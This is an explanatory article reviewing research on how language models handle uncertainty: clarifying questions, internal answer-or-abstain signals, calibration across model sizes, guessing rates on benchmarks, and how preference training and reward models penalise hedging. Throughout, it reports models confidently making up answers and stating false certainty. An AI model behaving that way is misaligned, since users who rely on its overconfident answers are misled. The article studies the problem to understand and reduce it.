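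Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made them ask clarifying questions even less often. Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%, and GPT-4o's from 0.5% to zero. The share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o recognised as ambiguous also fell, from 80% to 62%, although it rose for a few models. A passage about one version of *Annie* supplies an answer without showing which version the user meant. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for useful-looking answers and so discourages them from mentioning ambiguity.

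### When a clarifying question is worth asking

People often don't ask about ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in a Minecraft-like world. The builders didn't ask about any of the 16 phrases that could refer to more than one object or place, such as "the red end" of a row of blocks.

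The researchers gave language models the same conversations up to those points. Llama 2 13B asked no relevant questions. It asked one when told to think step by step, and three when given a worked example of such thinking. DeepSeek-R1 8B, a reasoning model, also asked three, and Llama 3.3 70B asked five. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps models ask useful questions.

This evidence is weak. The counts are tiny, and Llama 3.3, which asked the most, does not write a separate reasoning trace. The worked example given to Llama 2 included a clarifying question, which the model could have imitated. The prompt also required the models to ask whenever an instruction might be unclear, so the results don't conflict with the low rates that Su and Cardie found with a prompt that requested an answer.

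The human builders did ask when an instruction left out something they needed, such as a colour or an orientation. Often they placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?". This makes sense when mistakes are cheap to fix. A clarifying question costs a little every time, while a wrong guess costs more but only happens some of the time. If asking costs q, a wrong guess costs r, and the guess is right with probability p, asking pays when

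q < (1 − p) × r.

Suppose a builder is 80% sure which end is meant, and that fixing a mistake takes as much effort as asking three questions. Guessing then adds an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 questions' worth of effort, which is less than asking one question, so it is better to place the block. In the prednisone example, the owner can give the dog's weight in a few seconds and a wrong guess could cause a fivefold overdose, so the model should ask even if it is 99% sure.

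Asking a question can also be better than answering immediately in cases where abstaining would be worse. In the earlier example of a model that is 80% sure and faces a penalty of 3, answering earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns zero. A question that leads to the right answer earns one point minus a deduction for asking, so asking is better than answering immediately if the deduction is less than 0.8 points.

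These calculations assume that the user's reply settles the matter. The harm from a wrong guess also depends on whether anyone notices it. One builder guessed what "the same thing on the other side" meant and had to redo a lot of work, but the other person was watching and could correct the mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot who played Annie may never find out that the answer was about a different film, so a chatbot has more reason to ask than the builders did.

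### How a familiar name can lead to a confident error

A model has to detect missing knowledge in a different way, because the question itself may be clear. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. They found a pathway, active by default, that makes Claude say it lacks the information to answer.

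For a question about which sport someone plays, it works as follows:

1. The question activates the "can't answer" features.
2. If Claude recognises the name, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress them.
3. Claude then answers that Jordan plays basketball.

The name "Michael Batkin" is unfamiliar to Claude, so the "can't answer" features stay active and Claude declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, Claude said fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

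The same thing can happen without any interference, because a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that other people had written. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which apparently switched off the pathway for declining, and Claude gave a plausible title instead. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. This explains how an error can come with no hedge, though the researchers caution that their method captures only part of the model's computation.

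*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found a similar signal in models that rarely act on it. Brzezinka asked 12 models about real and invented Polish people and cities, and trained probes on their activations just before the answer. The probes distinguished real names from invented ones in all four model families, but only one model, Gemma-4-12B, declined questions on its own. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers about obscure people and places.

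Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B along its familiarity direction. Making well-known names seem less familiar raised its refusals from 24% to 100%, and making unknown names seem more familiar lowered them from 73% to zero. Familiarity therefore affects whether this model answers, but it isn't the only influence. Among the unfamiliar athletes, activations in later layers, nearer the output, predicted which ones Gemma would decline to describe, while the familiarity score did not.

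### Signals to abstain that are too weak

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point at which such signals fail to change the reply. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its scores for two possible first tokens:

Δ = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention.

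A positive Δ indicates a preference for answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Δ was usually higher for answerable questions, but it was also positive for 27% of unanswerable ones on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find out which parts of each model produced this preference, the researchers learned a scaling factor for every part and checked which parts mattered. Typically only about 5% did. The parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the preference.

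The 27% figure alone doesn't show that the models detected the problem and failed to act on it, because they may not have detected it in every case. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher Δ than a randomly chosen unanswerable one only 81% of the time. A small classifier using the activity of the important parts provides better evidence. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences did, and it abstained needlessly less than half as often. Although it learned from labelled examples, it could only have done better if those parts contained information that the models were not using fully.

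This differs from Anthropic's account, in which declining is the default and recognition turns it off. Both could be right, because the models and questions differ. Anthropic's examples depend on names, while Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and questions whose accompanying text lacked the information needed to answer them.

If the signal is too weak, strengthening it should change the reply. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of questions that were identical except for a detail that made one ambiguous, such as when "the film *Casino Royale*" or "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" came out. They used the average difference in activations between the two versions as an ambiguity direction. Qwen normally gave the wrong answer, 1940, when asked when "the bill" was introduced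 to the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, Qwen reasoned that there were several laws and asked the user which bill they meant.

Steering also made Qwen abstain on more of the clear questions, so it made the model more likely to abstain but not reliably better at choosing when. The researchers found a second direction, for missing knowledge, by replacing real names with invented ones. The two directions had a similarity of only 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Even so, subtracting the ambiguity direction made Qwen abstain less on questions about invented names. The two kinds of doubt therefore seem to be mostly separate inside the model but to affect its replies in partly the same way.

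### Confidence in an answer to a bad question

Every question in the GPT-4o experiment had a correct answer, so low confidence was a sensible reason to abstain. But a model can also be confident in its answer to a question that nobody can answer or that rests on a false assumption. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether a model's confidence identifies such questions. Wagner used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and scored each signal by how well it separated two groups of questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

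Confidence in the answer separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with scores of 0.64–0.84, but barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with scores of 0.54–0.67. Probes that read the models' activations before the answer scored 0.97–0.99 at identifying unanswerable questions, but much of their performance came from the questions' wording. A simple classifier that used only the question's words, without a language model, scored 0.87.

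Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The wording of these questions was a much weaker clue, and the word-based classifier scored only 0.59. Confidence in the answer was nearly useless, at 0.50–0.58. Asking the models directly whether the question was sound scored 0.67 at best, and probes scored 0.69–0.73. So the models' activations contained some real information about false assumptions, but much less than the first test suggested.

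Wagner then tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 questions that rested on a false assumption and 120 that did not. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false assumption. When instructed to point out any false assumption, it objected to 74% of the faulty questions but also to 57% of the sound ones. The instruction made Llama much more likely to object but did little to help it choose which questions to object to.

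Using a probe to decide which questions should come with the instruction worked better. Llama then objected to 42% of the faulty questions and 14% of the sound ones, so about three-quarters of its objections were to faulty questions, compared with just over half before. However, it also let more false assumptions pass. The objections themselves were often unreliable too. When every question came with the instruction, an automatic check confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit corrections of false assumptions, although the check probably missed some valid ones.

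## What parameter count changes and what it does not

The claim that larger models handle doubt better can mean that their confidence matches their accuracy more closely (better calibration), that they hedge or abstain more, or that they commit to an answer later. Parameter count could affect any one of these without affecting the others. Most of the research concerns calibration. Studies of hedging and abstention usually count abstentions, and there has been very little direct testing of whether larger models commit later.

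### Early evidence on calibration

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reports that among question-answering models with up to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that larger networks would be worse calibrated.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions with lettered options to four base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, all with the same training setup. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to a letter. Calibration improved with size on almost every test.

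Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the format of the options, and both fell when "none of the above" replaced the last one. Even the 52B model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and putting 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help. Abstaining requires something similar, because a model must reject every answer it can think of. The 52B model lacked this ability even though it was well calibrated on lists without that option.

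The researchers also asked the models to judge their own answers. The answers a model rated more likely true than false were right more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Larger models were therefore better at checking answers, although their judgements were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

In a further experiment, the models were trained to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the 52B model's predictions scored 0.86 on trivia after training on trivia, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Larger models transferred this skill to new tasks better, but even the largest did so unevenly.

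All of these results come from base models. In a quick test of an RLHF-trained version, calibration looked very poor, but Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed it by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities without changing their order. RLHF had apparently made the probabilities too extreme but left much of the underlying information intact.

### Fewer non-answers and more wrong answers

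Two years later, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) seemed to show that larger models were becoming less cautious. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They worded each task in 15 ways and sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

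As base models grew, they gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided fewer questions. To track this, the researchers calculated how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a right one:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + avoidant replies).

Suppose a small model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong. Of the 80 questions it doesn't get right, it answers 30 wrongly, a rate of about 38%. If a larger model gets 50 right, avoids 10 and gets 40 wrong, its rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The larger model is much more accurate, but a user who asks it something it doesn't know is far more likely to get a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that this rate increased greatly with scale.

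Post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers than base models of the same size, so size was only part of the cause. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

However, the "avoidant" category includes any output that fails to answer the question, not only cautious ones. A small base model might respond to a sum by writing another sum, and much of the avoidance in base models was of this sort. A larger model that gives a wrong total has at least produced the kind of answer the user wanted, so larger models may produce fewer of these non-answers without being less cautious.

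The results by difficulty are better evidence of a problem. A cautious model should decline more often as questions get harder, but the rate of declining rarely rose as fast as the error rate. No model had a range of easy questions on which it could be trusted completely, with the partial exception of GPT-4 on science. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, so they could not make up for the models' failure to decline.

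### Calibration over meanings

Kadavath and colleagues could read a model's confidence from a single letter. This does not work for open questions, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence over meanings instead:

1. Ask the model the same question 50 times, letting it sample its words according to their probabilities.
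2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Take the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the 50 as its confidence.
4. Check across many questions whether the confidence matches the share of these answers that are right.

If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model is 70% confident in Paris. It is calibrated over meanings if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

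No one trains base models to do this. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it comes from learning to predict text. Suppose a model puts a probability q on its favourite group of answers, and that group is right with frequency a. The part of the training loss that depends on q is, on average,

−a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = a. For a model that is 70% confident and 60% right, this comes to 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Training rewards any such reduction, so a well-trained base model should not leave many of them unused. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. That training actually finds the adjustments is an assumption, for which they have only partial theoretical support.

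A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first word. It can do this only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". It does not need to predict whether Paris is correct. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no prediction for models that have to work an answer out.

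### Base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, and asked the models for a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. In a more detailed analysis, the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often do not disclose how much data and computation went into a model. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among the base models.

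This does not contradict the earlier results on multiple-choice questions, which measured something else. To choose a letter, a model must select an answer and then match it to its letter. Small models may be poor at the second step. This explanation fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that format and worked examples affected calibration, but no one has tested it directly.

Accuracy can also make larger models look better calibrated than they are. A model that always puts 100% on one answer has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. A model that does this and is right 40% of the time has an error of 0.60. One that is right 90% of the time has an error of 0.10, though its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relationship between accuracy and calibration beyond the limit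 that the share of wrong answers places on calibration error.

Post-training had a much clearer effect than size. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. To see which stage of training was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also been through DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better. This is consistent with the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as base training and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one family of models.

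Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on the maths problems, even in base models, which were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but many other attempts went wrong in different ways. A model might reach the right answer in 28 of 50 attempts and so count as only 56% confident. When they reasoned, the instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on the school-level problems, but they were overconfident on the harder, competition-style ones.

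To check the proposed cause, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each add-on was trained to predict its model's answers from the question alone. The model was usually well calibrated where the add-on predicted its answers well. Calibration depended on this predictability, which also seemed to determine whether an answer came before or after the written reasoning in the truncation experiments.

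### Calibrated models that do not hedge

Better calibration over meanings does not imply more hedging, because a user normally sees only one answer. A base model that is 20% confident in its most likely answer and right 20% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it may still reply "Rome" with no sign of doubt. The uncertainty shows only when someone asks again and gets a different city.

Operators can use this variation to decide when the model should abstain. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers from Google's PaLM and counted how many matched its main answer. On trivia questions, this measure had a calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.21 for the probability of the answer's exact wording. They report that repeated sampling was the most reliable guide to abstention across model sizes.

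It did not show which questions were ambiguous. The best method classified 58% of the questions correctly on a set where 53% were ambiguous, so calling every question ambiguous would have done nearly as well. A model can give the same answer ten times because it has missed the other readings of a question.

### Abstention within and across model families

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention in models that answer questions about what a household robot has seen. Half of the 3,272 questions lacked something needed for an answer. One asked what was on "the white cabinet" in a home with several, and another asked who had put a vase on a table when the video showed only the vase.

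The paper concludes that larger size helps within a model family but not reliably across families. Its results include Qwen3-VL, whose "thinking" versions reason before they answer. The test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the rate of needless abstention can be calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Parameters | Abstained when unanswerable | Abstained when answerable | Thinking version, unanswerable | Thinking version, answerable |
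|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.6% | 11.9% | 25.6% | 8.6% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 6.7% | 27.1% | 6.1% |
| 8B | 33.9% | 7.5% | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| 32B | 31.3% | 4.5% | 21.7% | 2.0% |

In the ordinary versions, the gap between the first two rates grew from 12 percentage points at 2B to 26 at 8B, but only to 27 at 32B. The larger models were better at choosing when to abstain but did not abstain much more often overall, and the 32B model abstained about as often as the 2B one. The thinking versions gained less from size, and the 32B one had the lowest abstention rate on the unanswerable questions.

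Differences between families were larger than any in this table. The 4B Qwen3-VL abstained on 27% of the unanswerable questions in the main comparison, ahead of GPT-5 at 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 43%, far below the human score of 91%. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to training and to how the models connect images with text, but they did not vary either. For text-only models, *AbstentionBench* found that the size of Llama models had almost no effect on abstention.

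### Guessing rates in current models

Recent models are far more capable than those Zhou and colleagues tested, but their tendency to guess still varies greatly. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. It has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including refusals. Zhou and colleagues used the same ratio, and "guessing rate" is a plainer name for it.

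Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Both are capable models, so high capability alone does not determine the guessing rate.

A small model does not necessarily guess more. On a version of the leaderboard from after GPT-6 Astra's release, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as having the lowest guessing rate, at 1%. A model can achieve this, however little it knows, by declining to answer almost every question it does not know the answer to. The highest accuracy on the same leaderboard was 67%, from Claude Fable 5.1.

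The guessing rate can also change sharply from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. The rate fell by 38 percentage points between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Such large changes with so little change in knowledge suggest that post-training determines much of the guessing rate, although the companies may also have changed the models' size.

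A model with a high guessing rate can still give few wrong answers, because the rate covers only the questions it lacks the answer to, and an accurate model has fewer of those. A model that is right on 67% of questions and guesses on half of the rest is wrong on about 17% of all questions. A model that is right on 20% and guesses on only a quarter of the rest is wrong more often, on 20%.

### Removing the right answer

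A low guessing rate can come from good judgement or from a general habit of declining to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* separates the two by asking each question in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions include the option "I abstain from answering". Eight models answered each version of 194 questions about Arctic science three times, all at high reasoning effort.

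The first two columns of figures below come directly from the paper, and its overall scores imply the approximate figures in the last column.

| Model | Abstained, right answer available | Rise when it was removed | Answered correctly when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5 points | 52% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 1.9 points | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 2.6 points | 57% |
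| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 3.9 points | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 10.8 points | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 6.2 points | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 2.5 points | 31% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 11.1 points | 34% |

The models differed far more in how often they abstained than in how they responded to the missing answer. Only the rises for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra were statistically significant after correction for testing eight models.

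The last column shows how much each abstention rate could have risen, since a model that had picked the right answer should abstain once that answer is removed. ChatGPT Astra was right on about 34% of the questions, so its abstention rate could have risen by about 34 points, but it rose by 11. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol's rate could have risen by about 58 points, but it rose by 2. Even the best of these models mostly chose another answer when the correct one they had picked was removed. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same weakness with "none of the above" in 2022.

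Among the three Claude models, Fable 5.1 responded most to the missing answer and Sonnet 5 least. This would match the Qwen3-VL results if Fable is the largest and Sonnet the smallest, but Anthropic does not disclose their sizes. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some may have a faulty answer key.

### Cautious on one test and rash on another

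Whether Anthropic's or Google's models look more careful depends on the test. On the unanswerable robot questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained only 1% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most cautious model. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about half of the questions it did not get right (a guessing rate of 48%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed far more often.

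One reason is that the tests involve different kinds of doubt. AA-Omniscience mostly tests whether a model recognises that it lacks a fact, while the robot questions test whether it notices that the question or the video is missing something. Wagner's experiments showed that a model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether the question is sound, so a model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other.

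The measures also have different denominators. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, declines 20 and gets 20 wrong, its abstention rate is 20% (20 of all 100 questions) and its guessing rate is 50% (20 of the 40 it did not get right). A reader could use either number to call the model bold or fairly careful.

This cannot explain everything. ChatGPT Astra in the Arctic study is presumably GPT-6 Astra. When the right answer was available, it was correct on about 34% of questions, abstained on 63% and was wrong on about 3%. Its guessing rate was therefore roughly 4%, compared with 51% on AA-Omniscience. The Arctic test lists abstention alongside the answers, and earlier work has shown that this can make models abstain much more. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had the same option and almost never used it, so the option's effect must depend on how the developer trained the model. The two tests also differed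 in subjects and effort settings.

### Whether larger models commit later

A larger model should often settle on an answer sooner than a smaller one on the same question, because it can recall more facts and do more calculation before it writes anything. Premature confidence rose from the 1.7B to the 8B base Qwen3 models, which is one sign of this.

Garcia's arithmetic experiment found the opposite. After three steps of working, the 7B model had reached less than a third of its final accuracy, compared with about half for the 3B model. With only two models, this could reflect how each one divides a solution into steps. In Scalena and colleagues' tests, gemma-4-26B settled on its answers much earlier in its reasoning than gpt-oss-20b did, although the two have similar total parameter counts. The model family can easily outweigh any effect of size on when a model settles on an answer.

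### What a clean test of size needs

Most comparisons of current models cannot isolate the effect of parameter count. The leading companies rarely disclose their models' sizes, and the models also differ in training data, post-training and effort settings. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and it isn't obvious whether the total or the active number should matter more for how far a model reasons before committing to an answer.

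The BLOOM models come closer to isolating the effect of parameter count. The six base models have between 559 million and 176 billion parameters and were trained on nearly the same amount of text. Each also has a fine-tuned counterpart, so researchers can separate the effect of size from that of post-training. But training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more computation, so training computation rises along with parameter count, both by a factor of about 315 from the smallest model to the largest.

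A modern version would train models of several sizes on the same data, give them identical post-training, and test them before and after it. The prompt and effort setting would have to stay the same, and the questions would have to include answerable and unanswerable ones, with and without a listed option to abstain. Researchers could then sample repeated answers to measure calibration, score the replies for hedging and abstention, and cut the reasoning traces short to find when each answer became fixed.

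Researchers comparing model sizes would also need to account for how many of the questions each model can answer. If a 70B model hedges less than a 7B model on the same questions, that may be because it can answer more of them correctly. Researchers could choose a separate set of questions for each model, so that each gets about half of its set right. Training each size more than once would also help, because two runs of the same recipe can differ, and with only one run per size researchers can't tell how much of a gap is due to chance.

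## How training on human preferences affects hedging

When post-training makes a model guess more, critics often blame preference training. They argue that people prefer confident replies, so models learn to stop hedging. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and that confident assertions therefore earn higher rewards. The paper does not test this experimentally, but researchers have tested most of the steps in its argument.

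### From paired replies to a trained model

In RLHF, the reward model learns from pairs of replies to score the one that people chose above the one they rejected. For each pair, its loss is

−log σ(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of zero predicts that raters will split evenly. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of them will choose the higher-scoring reply.

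The language model is then trained on these scores, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. This training maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, which developers measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

Suppose the original model hedges half the time, a hedged reply scores 1 lower than a plain one, and β is 0.5. The hedged reply's probability shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/0.5) ≈ 0.135 relative to the plain one, so its new share is

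0.135/(1 + 0.135) ≈ 12%.

A gap of 1 means that raters still chose the hedged reply 27% of the time, so training can nearly eliminate hedged replies that raters only moderately dislike. A smaller β amplifies the dislike further. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 has the same effect, even though it means raters chose the plain reply only 55% of the time.

DPO trains a model toward the same optimum. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that a DPO model implies a reward of β × log(new probability ÷ old probability), which is the formula above rearranged.

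The formula raises the share of whichever reply scores higher, whether confident or hedged. If the hedged reply scored 1 higher instead, its share would rise from 50% to 88%. Real training only approximates the optimum, but the direction of the shift depends on which kind of reply the reward model has learned to score higher.

### Early evidence on raters and users

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, investigated when in training hedges disappear. They gave models multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to indicate how certain they were. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version used more hedges than certainty markers such as "I'm 100% certain", while the RLHF version used more certainty markers.

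They then tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers with a certainty marker 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. In the human feedback datasets behind that reward model, raters disliked uncertainty but did not prefer stated certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and certainty markers appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones.

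One likely reason the RLHF models used more certainty markers is that the prompts asked for some indication of certainty, which a plain answer doesn't give. Of the two remaining options, the certainty marker scored 2.68 points higher.

The reward model also seems to have exaggerated the raters' dislike of hedging. It scored plain answers 5.89 points higher than hedged ones, which implies that people would choose the plain answer more than 99% of the time. The preference in the datasets is weaker, though the comparison is rough because replies there differ in many ways besides hedging.

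Removing a hedge matters because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI agent's answers to hard questions about capitals, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on both plain statements and answers with certainty markers about 90% of the time, and looked up hedged answers about 90% of the time.

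In a second experiment, new participants saw full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. When the agent's wording always matched its accuracy, they chose well 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers with certainty markers during the first 20 rounds, and chose well only 86% of the time even after the wording became accurate. A group that saw five needless hedges instead recovered to 98%. With 25 people per group, these figures are approximate, but they suggest that false certainty harms people's later choices more than needless hedging does.

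### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models also favour high confidence when a reply states it as a number. They took pairs of replies from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When the two replies differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, even if people had rejected that reply.

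The researchers tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5).

Here r is the reply's score without its confidence statement, the average covers recent replies, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that states 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. Neither correction needs new human labels.

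The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first. The last column is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answers ranked above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
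| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| RLHF, retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| RLHF, adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Both corrections reduced the calibration error and kept the gain in accuracy. But the model's stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so on this test the model mostly learned to state lower numbers. The separation improved slightly on some other tests. Scores on a test of conversation stayed close to those of ordinary RLHF.

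Ordinary RLHF also reduced the calibration error here, as it did on 9 of the 12 tests of Llama 3 8B, although Leng and colleagues describe it as making calibration worse. Most of the improvement came from higher accuracy, while average confidence rose only slightly, from roughly 93% to 94%. These confidence figures are the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident throughout. For Mistral 7B, the other model they tested, calibration error rose slightly on some tests and fell slightly on others.

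### The penalty in newer reward models

The bias against hedges has survived into recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" in five reward models. They argue that a reward model that is capable of the task should rank the four possible replies in this order:

1. a plain right answer
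2. a hedged right answer
3. a hedged wrong answer
4. a plain wrong answer

All five reward models picked the right answer over a plain wrong answer less often when the right answer was hedged, by 22.6 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points for the reward model that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had tested, and by 23 to 31 points for the four newer ones. This doesn't prove that the bias has grown, because the older model was close to guessing on some of the tasks and had less accuracy to lose.

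Skywork-Llama-8B led a major leaderboard for reward models at the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored a hedged right answer higher than a plain wrong one only 46% of the time. Hedging would have been most appropriate on questions where it had ranked a wrong answer above the right one, but even there it scored the plain version of the right answer higher than the hedged version 99% of the time.

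Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging without retraining the reward models. They averaged the difference in activations between hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then removed that component before the reward model computed its score. The average penalty for hedging fell to less than 2 points in every model, and accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the plain version higher 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 34% of the time when it had not. The reward model therefore contained useful information about its own reliability, which the penalty had obscured. The researchers did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so nobody knows yet how much its hedging would improve.

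### Ten samples with the same answer

Preference training can also make a model overconfident without removing any hedges. Suppose a base model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and on questions like this its favourite answer is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores A higher by 1, perhaps only because that reply reads better, and β is 0.5, the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 to

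1.5 × exp(2) ≈ 11.

The trained model now answers A 92% of the time, but A is no more likely to be right. This fits the finding that Mistral 7B was miscalibrated after DPO but not after supervised fine-tuning alone.

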